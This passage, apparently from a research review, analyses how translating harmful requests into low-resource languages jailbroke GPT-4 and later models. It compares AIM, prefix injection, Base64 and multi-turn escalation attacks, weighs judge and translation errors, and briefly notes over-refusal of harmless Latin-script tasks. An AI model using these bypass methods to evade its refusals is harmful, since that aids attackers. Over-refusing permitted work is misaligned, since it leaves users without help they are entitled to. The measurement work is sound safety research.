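At the other extreme, if every request that worked in another language also worked in Zulu, the combined rate would be 53%, the rate for Zulu alone. The observed 79% is much nearer to the first figure. The successes overlapped somewhat, presumably because GPT-4 was more likely to refuse some requests than others, but a request that failed in one language still had a good chance of succeeding in another.

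Each tier had about the same number of attempts, so the counting method does not explain the difference between tiers. The same calculation gives about 29% for the middle tier and 13% for the four translated high-resource languages, compared with the observed 22% and 11%. The average success rate for a single language is 35% in the low-resource tier, 8% in the middle tier and 3% in the high-resource tier.

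Yong and colleagues describe translation as on par with or better than the strongest jailbreaks of the time, but this comparison depends on how attempts are counted. One of the jailbreaks they compare it with is AIM, a popular role-play prompt that succeeded on 55.77% of the same requests. AIM had one attempt per request, while translation had four. With one attempt per request, translation into Zulu succeeded on 53.08%, slightly below AIM. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, warn against this kind of comparison because the two rates estimate different quantities.

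### Unclear replies and the value of the answers

In Hmong and Guarani, about two thirds of GPT-4's replies were unclear. Often the model just named the language or translated the request into English. Other replies repeated phrases, explained a word from the request without giving any advice, or misread the request, such as by mistaking a computer script for a play. Yong and colleagues did not investigate how much of this came from bad translation and how much from GPT-4's weak command of the languages.

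Leaving out the unclear replies changes the order of the languages. Of the clear replies in Hmong, 86% answered the request, compared with 76% in Zulu, 49% in Scots Gaelic and 47% in Guarani. The modest overall success rates in Hmong and Scots Gaelic therefore have different causes. GPT-4 refused 45% of the requests in Scots Gaelic but under 5% in Hmong, where attacks failed mainly because it could not follow the conversation. A model that understood Hmong better but had not learned to refuse requests in it would be more dangerous.

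Yong and colleagues found many of the clear answers coherent and harmful, but less detailed than those the AIM attack produced in English. Souly and colleagues, who could not reproduce the Scots Gaelic result, point out that the original paper cut its printed example short. The full reply they obtained to the same request contained nothing anyone could act on.

Some answers were also less harmful than the label suggests. For example, one of the successes Yong and colleagues print is a Zulu reply that recommends using a virtual private network to get around government censorship. AdvBench is also less varied than its size implies. According to Souly and colleagues, 24 of its 520 requests are for bomb-making instructions.

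Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, later measured how much the scoring method can affect the reported success rate. They ran an attack with the same four languages on three small open-weight models, using 50 AdvBench requests, and scored the replies in several ways. A search for stock refusal phrases counted 144 of the 150 cases as successes (96.0%), while a language model applying Souly and colleagues' scoring rules counted four (2.7%). One of the models, Vicuna-7B, simply translated the request back into English in 31 of 50 replies.

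When scored by that stricter judge, the translated requests succeeded less often than the same requests in plain English, which succeeded in 12 of the 150 cases. This result does not carry over directly to GPT-4, which was far better at these languages than a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Yong and colleagues also read the replies and would have labeled one that was only a translation as unclear. But the result fits the other evidence that when a model does not refuse a request in a low-resource language, it has often failed to understand the request.

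The 2023 success rates are therefore weak evidence that the answers would have helped anyone do harm. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) found that attacks using ciphers and low-resource languages produced much less useful answers than their refusal rates would suggest, but warns that these attacks may become a greater threat in models that handle those languages better.

### Older attacks on the same model

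Yong and colleagues also ran four of the attacks that Wei and colleagues had tried on an earlier GPT-4 that spring.

| Attack | Earlier GPT-4, 32 requests | gpt-4-0613, 520 requests |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3% | 0.96% |
| Prefix injection | 22% | 2.50% |
| Refusal suppression | 25% | 11.92% |
| Base64, for both request and reply | 34% | 0.19% |
| AIM | 75% | 55.77% |

On the newer model, translating requests into any of the four low-resource languages worked far more often than asking for an affirmative opening, which worked on 13 of 520 requests. Yong and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have added protection against prefix injection and Base64.

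The two columns also differ in their requests and in who labeled the replies, and such differences can have a large effect on the success rate. Deng and colleagues ran AIM in English on the same gpt-4-0613, with their own 315 requests and an automated judge, and it succeeded on 28.25%, about half the rate in the table. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) differ by a factor of 3.2.

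This factor is a rough yardstick for the declines in the table. The odds of success fell by a factor of about 2.4 for AIM and 2.5 for refusal suppression, so differences in requests and labels could account for both. The odds fell by a factor of 11 for prefix injection and more than 250 for Base64. Even if the true rate for prefix injection on the earlier model was 11%, the bottom of its margin of error, the odds fell by a factor of almost five. OpenAI had very probably made the model more resistant to Base64, and probably to prefix injection.

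The figures do not show whether OpenAI trained on these particular attacks, improved refusals in general or added a filter. AIM, which also dictates how the reply begins, still succeeded more than half the time, so any protection against requested openings did not extend to AIM's combination of techniques. The figures also do not show that translation was harder to fix than prefix injection, because published versions of the older attacks had been available for months, whereas the study of translation had only just come out.

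### Accidental and deliberate misuse

Deng and colleagues were concerned with ordinary speakers of these languages as well as attackers. A person in distress who asks about self-harm in Swahili may get dangerous advice where an English speaker would get a refusal. The researchers therefore tested an "unintentional" situation, in which someone asks in their own language, and an "intentional" one, in which an attacker adds a jailbreak prompt to the translated request.

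"Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models" reports a trial of 15 requests in 30 languages, in which ChatGPT's average rate of unsafe replies was about 11% in high-resource languages and 55% in low-resource ones. For the main test, the researchers added 300 requests from Anthropic's red-teaming data and had native speakers translate all 315 into nine languages to create a dataset called MultiJail.

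In the unintentional situation, ChatGPT and GPT-4 each gave unsafe replies to fewer than 1% of the English requests. Across the other nine languages, the rate of unsafe replies averaged 10.19% for ChatGPT and 5.96% for GPT-4. GPT-4's averages for high-, middle- and low-resource languages were 3.60%, 4.13% and 10.16%, so nearly all of the increase across the three tiers was between the middle and low tiers.

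These rates look much lower than those of Yong and colleagues, but the two studies tested the same version of GPT-4 and mostly agree on the languages they share:

| GPT-4's rate of harmful answers | Yong and colleagues | Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96% | 0.95% |
| Italian | 0.58% | 2.54% |
| Chinese | 2.69% | 3.49% |
| Arabic | 3.65% | 3.49% |
| Thai | 10.38% | 5.08% |
| Bengali | 13.27% | 12.70% |

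The difference probably comes mainly from the choice of languages. Bengali, Swahili and Javanese have tens or hundreds of millions of speakers and far more text online than Hmong or Guarani. The steepest rise in harmful answers came in languages that MultiJail does not cover.

When Deng and colleagues replaced the native speakers' translations with machine translations, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate rose slightly, to 11.15%. An attacker therefore did not need to know the language, at least if translation software handled it well.

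In the intentional situation, the researchers put the AIM jailbreak prompt, in English, before each translated request. ChatGPT's unsafe rate was 72.06% with English requests and averaged 80.92% across the other languages. GPT-4's corresponding rates were 28.25% and 40.71%. The amount of training text in a language hardly mattered any more. GPT-4's unsafe rate averaged 40.21% for high-resource languages, 37.14% for medium-resource languages and 44.76% for low-resource languages, and Italian requests produced unsafe answers slightly more often than Swahili ones. Deng and colleagues suggest that the jailbreak prompt largely determined the model's response, so the language of the request had little effect.

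Translating the AIM prompt weakened the attack. ChatGPT's average rate of unsafe output fell from 80.92% to 58.66%, and it fell most in low-resource languages, probably because the model could not follow the long, complicated prompt in those languages. A model's poor command of a language can therefore weaken its refusals, but it can also protect against attacks that require the model to follow complicated instructions.

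With the AIM jailbreak prompt added, GPT-4 gave an unsafe reply in at least one language to 79.05% of the MultiJail requests, compared with 27.30% without it. The similarity to the 79.04% from Yong and colleagues is a coincidence, because their figure covers four low-resource languages with no jailbreak prompt, while the MultiJail figure covers nine languages of all resource tiers with AIM.

Deng and colleagues also tried a fix they called Self-Defence, in which the model produces its own multilingual safety data. They had ChatGPT write 50 English examples, about a third of them unsafe requests with suitable replies, and translate them into the nine languages. Fine-tuning ChatGPT on the resulting 500 examples lowered its average unsafe rate from 10.19% to 3.95%, or from 80.92% to 60.00% when the requests were combined with the AIM prompt. The training and test languages were the same, so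 the result does not show whether the improvement would extend to other languages.

When the researchers raised the proportion of safety examples in the training data from none to all, the share of safe replies rose from about 60% to 91%, but average accuracy on two multilingual benchmarks fell from about 47% to 35%. They suspect that accuracy fell because the generated refusals were too brief, and that fuller explanations might lower it less.

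### Widely spoken languages

The gap also appeared in some of the world's most widely spoken languages. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *All Languages Matter*, built XSafety, a benchmark with 2,800 test items in each of ten languages. They adapted most of it from a Chinese safety benchmark, removed items tied to Chinese culture and had professional translators correct the machine translations.

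| Unsafe replies | English | Average of other languages |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.0% | 15.9% |
| PaLM-2 (Google) | 10.3% | 18.7% |
| Llama-2-Chat (Meta) | 14.6% | 23.6% |
| Vicuna | 6.0% | 33.4% |

Every model was safest in English. ChatGPT gave unsafe responses most often in Bengali (37.4%), followed by Japanese (21.0%) and Hindi (18.3%).

Wang and colleagues relate the differences between languages to the amount of training text in each. OpenAI had not published the language mix of ChatGPT's training data, so the researchers used that of the older GPT-3 as a guide. ChatGPT seems to give more unsafe replies in languages with very little training data, such as Bengali, but among better-supported languages, more data did not reliably mean fewer unsafe replies. German made up 1.47% of GPT-3's training data and Chinese only 0.10%, yet ChatGPT gave unsafe replies to 14.7% of the German items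 and 8.1% of the Chinese ones.

ChatGPT itself classified the replies as safe or unsafe, and people agreed with it in 88.5% of a sample of 1,400 cases. With that many errors, small differences between languages mean little. The gap between English and the other languages is better supported, because in a separate check of 4,000 replies from two of the models, human annotators found 2.3% of ChatGPT's English replies unsafe, compared with 5.8% to 10.6% in seven other languages.

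XSafety also measures more than refusal. In the category where ChatGPT did worst outside English, a model must choose which of two everyday actions is physically safe, and it can fail because it lacks the knowledge rather than because it agrees to a harmful request. The averages are therefore not attack success rates.

One experiment suggests that ChatGPT could apply some of its English safety training in other languages when prompted to. Wang and colleagues instructed the model to think in English before replying in the user's language, and tested it in Chinese, Russian, Japanese and French on three difficult categories. The average rate of unsafe responses fell from 16.8% to 9.7%. In Russian it fell from 13.0% to 2.7%, but in Japanese only from 23.7% to 20.3%. The instruction did not change the model's training, so the model could already respond more safely, at least in Russian.

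### Whether the gap comes from pretraining or safety training

With commercial models, researchers could only guess where the gap arose. For *The Language Barrier* (2024), Shen, Tan and colleagues trained an open-weight model themselves to find out.

An initial test with AdvBench requests in nine high-resource and nine low-resource languages confirmed that GPT-4 gave harmful replies more often in the low-resource ones. The "following rate" is the share of replies that address the request, whether by answering or refusing, and the "harmful rate" is the share of those relevant replies that are harmful. GPT-4's harmful rate was 0% to 2% in the high-resource languages and 25% to 38% in the low-resource ones. Its following rate was lower in the low-resource languages, at 65% to 82%.

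They then compared versions of Llama-2-7B in five languages of each kind. They translated a public dataset of human preferences into all ten languages, so each language had the same amount of safety data. They trained the base model on this data with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then applied RLHF using a reward model trained on the translated preferences. For comparison, they also tested Meta's own chat version.

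| Llama-2-7B | Harmful rate, high-resource | Harmful rate, low-resource | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77.4% | 80.4% | 3.0 |
| SFT in all ten languages | 57.4% | 70.6% | 13.2 |
| SFT, then RLHF, in all ten languages | 66.0% | 78.0% | 12.0 |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 21.4 |

The base model was about equally harmful in high-resource and low-resource languages. Safety training lowered the rate of harmful responses in both groups, but much more in high-resource languages, even when the amounts of training data were equal. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on only Kamba, a low-resource language of Kenya, left the harmful rate in Kamba almost unchanged, at 75% compared with 74% before. SFT on English halved the rate in English, from 86% to 43%, but did not lower the average rate in low-resource languages.

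The reward model's low accuracy is a partial explanation. Given a good and a bad reply, it scored the good one higher 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones, where chance is 50%. If the scores are no better than chance, RLHF can't train the model to give better replies. But this version of RLHF left the model more harmful than SFT alone had, even in high-resource languages, so the experiment is better evidence of a weak reward model than of what RLHF can achieve.

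Shen and colleagues conclude that the gap appears during safety training but probably originates in pretraining. On their account, a model pretrained on little Igbo text represents the language too poorly to learn from fine-tuning to refuse harmful requests in Igbo, no matter how many examples it is given.

Their direct test of this idea gives it little support. They repeated the fine-tuning on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with further pretraining on multilingual text. The harmful rate in low-resource languages fell from 70.6% to 68.2%, which they took as a sign that such pretraining helps. But the rate in high-resource languages also fell by 2.4 points, from 57.4% to 55.0%, so the gap stayed at 13.2 points. The extra pretraining may have been too small to narrow it.

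Poor translation is another possible cause. The safety data in every language came from the same translation software, which was probably less accurate in Kamba or Igbo than in French. The low-resource languages would then have had as many training examples as the others, but of lower quality, and a reward model trained on garbled pairs would also score near chance. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that translation errors may have affected their measurements, and they could not afford a high-quality human evaluation.

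There is also reason to doubt the absolute rates they report. In their tests, Meta's chat model gave harmful answers to 30% of the relevant AdvBench requests in English. Nguyen and colleagues found no harmful answers to 50 such requests, and Deng and colleagues found a rate of 0.63% on their own dataset. The prompt format or a lenient judge might explain the difference. The comparison between languages is more trustworthy than the absolute rates because the same procedure produced the results for each language.

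The harmful rate also leaves out irrelevant replies, which were the majority of Llama 2's replies in low-resource languages. Multiplying the harmful rate by the share of relevant replies gives the share of all replies that were harmful. For Llama 2's chat version, this was about 32% in high-resource languages and 21% in low-resource ones, so an attacker would have had more success in high-resource languages. For GPT-4, the shares were about 1% and 22%.

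Translation worked as an attack on GPT-4 because GPT-4 knew the languages well enough to answer. Llama-2-chat also refused less often in low-resource languages, but it usually failed to give a relevant reply. Deng and colleagues likewise found that, on MultiJail, Llama-2-chat gave unsafe replies to only 1.69% of requests in low-resource languages but invalid replies to 33.12%.

Results for SeaLLM-v2, a model built for Southeast Asia, show that a developer can close much of the safety gap in chosen languages. SeaLLM-v2 was further pretrained and fine-tuned in Vietnamese, Thai and Javanese, and its unsafe rates in them were 2.86%, 4.44% and 6.03%, all lower than ChatGPT's or GPT-4's. In Bengali and Swahili, which were not among its target languages, the rates were 26.03% and 30.48%. Because the developers added pretraining and fine-tuning together, it is unclear which of the two made the difference.

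## How large the language gap is in the models of 2025 and 2026

Simply translating a harmful request into a low-resource language works far less well against recent models than it did against GPT-4 in 2023. The best recent models give harmful answers only a few percentage points more often in low-resource languages than in English, and some models give them more often in English. The gap is still wide in some smaller models, and few tests cover languages with little training text.

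### Five model families in ten languages

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test. It used the prompts from MultiJail, a dataset that Deng and colleagues built in 2023, on 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. The researchers ran each prompt ten times under several sampling settings and collected 1.9 million replies from 61 configurations of these models.

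The overall share of unsafe replies ranged from 2.3% to 4.4% for Claude, 2.9% to 3.0% for DeepSeek, 4.2% to 6.6% for GPT, 3.5% to 11.8% for Gemini and 5.3% to 28.1% for Grok. The GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, which is consistent with the 2023 studies. But 22 of the 61 configurations, including every Grok and DeepSeek configuration, gave unsafe replies most often in English. Grok's average share of unsafe replies was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

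A model can look safe in a language because it doesn't understand the request. Zhang and colleagues checked Grok's replies for this and found it in only 2.2% of them. After they corrected for it, Grok's unsafe rate was still 6 to 9 points higher in English than in any of the low-resource languages. On MultiJail, 16 of the 22 configurations that did worst in English are Grok models at different settings, so this result is less common across models than the count suggests. On a sample of XSafety, the 2023 benchmark by Wang, Tu and colleagues, 22 configurations also did worst in English, but these included eight GPT configurations and fewer from Grok. Zhang and colleagues have no tested explanation for why these configurations do worst in English.

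Replies in low-resource languages varied more from one attempt to the next. Even if the average rate of unsafe replies were the same in Swahili and English, someone who kept repeating each request would therefore get an unsafe reply to more requests in Swahili.

In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) also found that single translated requests now mostly fail. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, in Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful replies to more than 10% of the requests in any language, with 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Every model did best in English, but the differences between languages were small enough to be due to chance. The test used only 47 requests because the researchers kept only those that survived machine translation into the language and back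 almost intact.

They contrast these results with the 83.49% rate for Swahili that Deng and colleagues reported for ChatGPT in 2023, but this comparison overstates the improvement. The 83.49% must come from the test that added a jailbreak prompt, because ChatGPT's highest rate in any language without one was 28.25%.

### African languages

MultiJail's requests date from 2023 or earlier, and its only African language is Swahili. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in Amharic, Chichewa, Hausa, Igbo, Swahili, Xhosa and Yoruba. It sorted replies into harmful answers, refusals and "deflections", which neither answer nor refuse, usually because the model has misunderstood the request.

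| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, African languages | Refused, English | Refused, African languages | Deflected, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 39.9% | 38.1% | 56.3% | 17.8% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4o | 16.5% | 23.5% | 79.0% | 60.7% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8% | 9.3% | 90.7% | 83.1% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% | 2.4% | 76.0% | 53.6% | 44.0% |
| Grok 4 | 23.1% | 9.0% | 72.1% | 78.7% | 12.3% |
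| Grok 4.3 | 17.9% | 11.6% | 78.7% | 78.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9% | 32.6% | 81.0% | 43.4% | 24.0% |

The gap in harmful answers ranges from almost nothing for Gemini 3.1 Pro to nearly 19 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, inexpensive model. Grok 4 and Grok 4.3 again gave harmful answers more often in English. The requests and most of the languages differed from those Zhang and colleagues used, so the reversal is probably real.

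A refusal rate alone can mislead. Gemini's, for example, fell by 22 points outside English, but its deflection rate rose by nearly as much. *LSR* (2026), a smaller test of West African languages, reports only refusals. In that test, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about 2 million speakers. With 14 requests per language, one reply changes the rate by about seven points. The drop from English to Igala is too large to plausibly be chance, but some of the replies that were not refusals may have been useless.

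*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) covers ten African languages and some of the newest models. It pairs harmful requests with harmless ones about the same local situation, and a judge model scores each reply from 0 to 100 on how well it handles the risk and how well it is written. These scores are not attack success rates.

| Model | Safety, English | Safety, African languages | Writing, English | Writing, African languages |
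|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.8 | 96.7 | 99.0 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 87.8 | 82.7 | 93.3 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.5 | 68.5 | 73.5 | 46.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 66.9 | 47.1 | 53.7 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 | 32.2 | 74.1 | 8.4 |

The safety gap is 2 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 44 for Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from 2024. Azime and colleagues found that weaker models often failed to help with harmful requests only because their replies were garbled or incomplete. They call this "incidental non-assistance" and warn that counting it as refusal makes models look safer than they are. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, is from the same family as the highest-scoring model and might be biased toward it, but this would not affect the differences between the other models.

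### Attacks spread over a conversation

Marx and Dunaiski got much higher rates with conversations that approach a harmful goal gradually. They started with a dataset of English conversations in which people had jailbroken models, and kept 55 that translated well. In one test, software sent the translated messages in order, whatever the model replied. In the other, people (native speakers for the African languages) corrected the first message and then adapted the conversation as it went along.

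| Language | Scripted, seven models | Human testers, three models |
|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% |
| Swahili | 62.3% | 63.3% |
| Zulu | 49.1% | 61.7% |
| Xhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% |

The scripted conversations worked best in English, so using a low-resource language did not help the attacker. This was partly because the conversations had all been chosen for working in English. Replies in Zulu and Xhosa were also more often nonsensical or off topic. Deng and colleagues found in 2023 that translating a long jailbreak prompt similarly weakened it.

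Human testers raised the rates in Zulu and Xhosa by about 12 points, and Marx and Dunaiski conclude from this that translation quality is the critical factor. But human testers also raised the rate in English by 15 points, where there was no translation to correct. They could respond to the model's output, and they tested three models instead of seven. Individual skill also mattered, since the success rates of the three Zulu testers ranged from 29% to 79%. Better translation may well have helped, but the experiment can't separate its effect from these other differences.

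### Twelve South Asian languages

*IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) reports the highest jailbreak success rates of 2026, between 93% and 100% when the models could answer freely. It tested 12 models in 12 South Asian languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Urdu. However, the tasks were harmless. The researchers surrounded Wikipedia passages with instructions typical of jailbreaks and counted any reply without a refusal as a success. Complying with a harmless task produces nothing dangerous, so these rates provide little evidence about safety.

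A smaller part of the benchmark uses plainly harmful requests with no jailbreak. The share of these requests that models failed to refuse ranged from 12% (GPT-4o) to 21% (Llama 3.3 70B). This is better evidence, but it rests on only 60 requests, five in each language. For eight of the 12 models, an automatic check flagged none of the replies, so many of those counted as failures may have been harmless. The 12 languages do not include English, so the figures cannot show whether the models refuse more or less often in English than in other languages.

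Specializing in a region's languages did not make a model safer. Sarvam 1, which was built for Indian languages, failed to refuse 18% of the harmful requests. The check flagged 15% of its replies, and no other model had a higher share.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri also wrote some of the prompts in Latin letters, as many South Asians do online. When the models had to state whether they would comply, the average success rate fell from 75.5% in native scripts to 41.6% in Latin letters. Because the tasks were harmless, this mostly shows that models refuse legitimate work more often when it is written in Latin letters. It does not show whether they would also refuse harmful requests more often.

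### Translation errors, weak judges and borrowed prompts

A difference between two languages can come from the model, the translation or the judge. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate some of these causes with item response theory, a method that exam designers use to estimate a student's ability and a question's difficulty at the same time. They model the chance of a safe reply as

P(safe) = σ(α · [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]),

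where σ is the function that turns any number into a probability, as in Qi and colleagues' fine-tuning objective. On the model's side, θ is its general tendency to reply safely and δ is its adjustment for the language. On the other side, β is how hard the request is to handle safely in English, γ is the extra difficulty of the language for all requests, and τ is the extra difficulty of this particular request in this language. The factor α measures how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones. In English, δ, γ and τ are zero.

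Suppose α is 1, θ is 2 and β is 0. The model then replies safely in English 88% of the time. In a language with γ = 0.5 and no other adjustment, the rate falls to 82%. If one request also has τ = 1.5, perhaps because the translation hides what makes it dangerous, the rate for that request is 50%. An average over all requests would make this drop look like a modest weakness across the whole language.

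Including τ improved predictions of results the researchers had held back, from 0.888 to 0.940 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The share of requests with a notable gap of their own was largest in Javanese (44%) and Swahili (34%), compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. The requests with the largest gaps tended to involve theft, weapons and other physical harms. These estimates depend on the method's assumption that most requests have a τ close to zero.

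Measured translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but bad translations produced some of the most extreme values. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 of MultiJail's translations and found problems in 11%, although native speakers had also written them. One translation turned a request about stealing a car into a question about warming one up, so a safe reply to it doesn't show whether the model would refuse the original request. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 original English requests as benign or mostly harmless, including one about protecting a credit card from criminals.

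The judge's errors matter more as the true rates of harmful answers fall. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of requests in both English and Yoruba, and the judge catches all of them. If the judge also wrongly flags 1% of the safe replies in English and 4% in Yoruba, the measured rates are 3.0% and 5.9%. That apparent gap is almost as large as the one Akinode and colleagues measured for GPT-5.2.

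Judges seem to be less reliable outside English. Akinode and colleagues had three native speakers label each of 1,500 replies and found that their judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with people less often in lower-resource languages and less widely supported scripts. In Zhang and colleagues' study, agreement between the judge and human reviewers (Cohen's kappa) was 0.96 in English but 0.80 to 0.83 across all ten languages. The reviewers needed Google Translate for most of the languages, so some of the disagreement may have come from their own errors. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) points out that open-ended tests in weakly supported languages can conflate unsafe behavior with a basic failure of grammar.

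Even a perfect translation may not resemble what a local speaker would ask. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers examine 30 flawlessly translated requests with extreme values of τ. In 12 of them, the speakers found either a concept foreign to their culture or wording that sounded less threatening than the original.

TukaBench therefore includes requests adapted to African settings, as well as new ones that people in Nigeria wrote in English and native speakers of each language then localized. Models refused the culturally adapted requests least often, which suggests that translated benchmarks understate the problem. But the researchers used GPT-5.2 to filter out new requests that it easily refused, so selection explains part of the new requests' added difficulty. The filter also probably makes GPT-5.2 look worse than an unfiltered test would.

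### How little testing covers these languages

In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 survey by Yong, Bach and three other researchers, which covered nearly 300 publications and found a persistent and growing language gap in safety research. Their own review, from August 2026, kept 50 of about 1,500 papers, but this fraction does not measure the share of safety research devoted to other languages, because the search already targeted multilingual work. They report that African languages have fewer safety benchmarks than the languages of other multilingual regions. They also repeat the 79% success rate against GPT-4 from 2023 without explaining that it counts an attack as successful if any of several attempts worked.

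Developers' own tests leave out the languages where the gap was widest. In September 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, none of which is low-resource by the usual definitions. The model responded harmlessly 94.67% of the time without a system prompt and 99.53% of the time with the system prompt used on Anthropic's consumer website.

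The published rates combine all seven languages. If each language had equal weight, a seven-point drop in one of them would lower the combined rate by only one point. An outside summary of the earlier system card for Claude Mythos Preview, *Section 8*, describes the differences between the same seven languages as minimal, with 97.84% of responses harmless overall. This is reassuring for speakers of those languages but is little evidence of how safe the model is in Yoruba or Zulu. A test limited to well-resourced languages would have missed most of the increase in unsafe replies that Deng and colleagues found in GPT-4 in 2023.

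Anthropic ran these tests without the extra filters it uses in production, so they do not show how well the filters work in other languages either. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, centers on this distinction between the model and its filters. It says the cause of weaker safety outside English is unclear, since the model, the filters or both could be failing, and recommends testing each separately. Most tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks exist only in English.

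According to the brief, developers rarely do safety training in languages other than English, and when they do, they use only a few high-resource ones. Most multilingual benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. The Frontier Model Forum proposes full testing for priority languages, basic testing for others and a minimum standard for low-resource languages. Tests of jailbreaks should cover more languages than tests of ordinary use, because an attacker can choose any language the model understands.

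The brief also recommends reporting results separately for each language and checking automated judges in each one. It cites a joint exercise, led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, that translated over 6,000 prompts into ten languages. Automated judges disagreed with human experts most in Japanese and Telugu, so responses can be hard to grade even in a language with plenty of training text. Safeguards against jailbreaks were the weakest of those tested, especially outside English.

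Governments and companies have started to treat the lack of tests as a problem. According to the Forum, the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, signed in February 2026, recognize the need for stronger multilingual abilities and for evaluations in under-represented languages. Seven months later, Anthropic published a combined rate for seven languages, which falls well short of the Forum's recommendation to report each language separately.

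### Whether better understanding brings refusal with it

Models' understanding of low-resource languages is much better documented than their refusals in those languages. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Multilingual support* gives each model's scores on a translated MMLU exam as a percentage of its score in English.

| Model | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
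| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.2% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.5% | 97.2% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 96.6% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

The gap is nearly gone in the strongest model, but the smallest still scores 13% lower in Yoruba than in English. The exam is multiple choice, so it tests reading and knowledge more than writing. GPT-5.6 Luna's scores in AfriGuard suggest that writing is weaker.

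Better understanding of a language could make a model safer or less safe. A model that represents a harmful Yoruba request much as it represents the English version may refuse both. Or it may answer harmful requests that it once failed to understand, and answer them more competently.

The GPT models in TukaBench are the most direct evidence that refusal improved along with understanding. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, deflections in the African languages fell from 44% to 16% to 8%, so the models understood far more of the requests. Harmful answers also fell, from 38% to 24% to 9%, while refusals rose from 18% to 61% to 83%. If only understanding had improved, harmful answers would have increased.

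Leaving out the deflections gives a rough measure of how each model handles requests it understands. GPT-3.5 answered 68% of the remaining requests in the African languages and 41% in English. The figures were 28% and 17% for GPT-4o, and 10% and 6% for GPT-5.2. The gap shrank from 27 points to 4, but the rate in the African languages stayed at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate in English. Refusal seems to have improved in all the languages together, without the African ones catching up in relative terms.

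If deflections count as safe, the gap instead widens and then narrows. GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers slightly less often in the African languages than in English, while the rate was 7 points higher in the African languages for GPT-4o and 3.5 points higher for GPT-5.2. A model may be most vulnerable when it understands a language well enough to answer but has not yet learned to refuse reliably in it. GPT-4 was probably in that position with Zulu in 2023.

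AfriGuard supports the same conclusion, since the models that write best in African languages also have the smallest safety gaps. This evidence is weaker because a garbled reply can lower both the writing score and the safety score, and the companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety training. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of understanding the language.

On balance, the evidence suggests that refusal spreads to other languages as models understand them better, at least in the most capable models. But this doesn't happen automatically. Claude Haiku 4.5 deflected 24% of the requests in African languages, so it understood most of them, yet it answered more than twice as many as in English.

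The harmful answers that models still give may also be more useful than before. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, the rate of harmful answers in the African languages fell by a factor of about 2.5, so attackers would get more help overall only if each answer were more than about 2.5 times as useful. TukaBench's judge checks whether a reply substantially fulfills the harmful request but does not score its quality. Souly and colleagues' method could measure quality if someone first validated a judge in each language.

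## Whether the model fails to recognize harm or fails to act on it

Refusal rates show how often a model answers harmful requests in Swahili or Yoruba, but not why. The model may fail to recognize that a request is harmful, or it may recognize the harm and still not refuse. Both failures produce the same reply and are forms of mismatched generalization, but they need different fixes. A model that cannot recognize harm in Yoruba has to learn more Yoruba, while one that recognizes the harm might need only a small adjustment.

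To tell these two failures apart, researchers examine the numbers a model computes while it processes a request. This requires open-weight models, and most tests used ones with 7 to 14 billion parameters. "Recognizing" harm here means only that these numbers differ reliably between harmful and harmless requests.

### Turning a prompt into a score

A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, introduced the method that most later studies use. They ran chat models on harmful and harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group at the same layer and token position, and subtracted one average from the other. If μ_H and μ_N are the harmful and harmless averages, the direction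 between them is

v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖,

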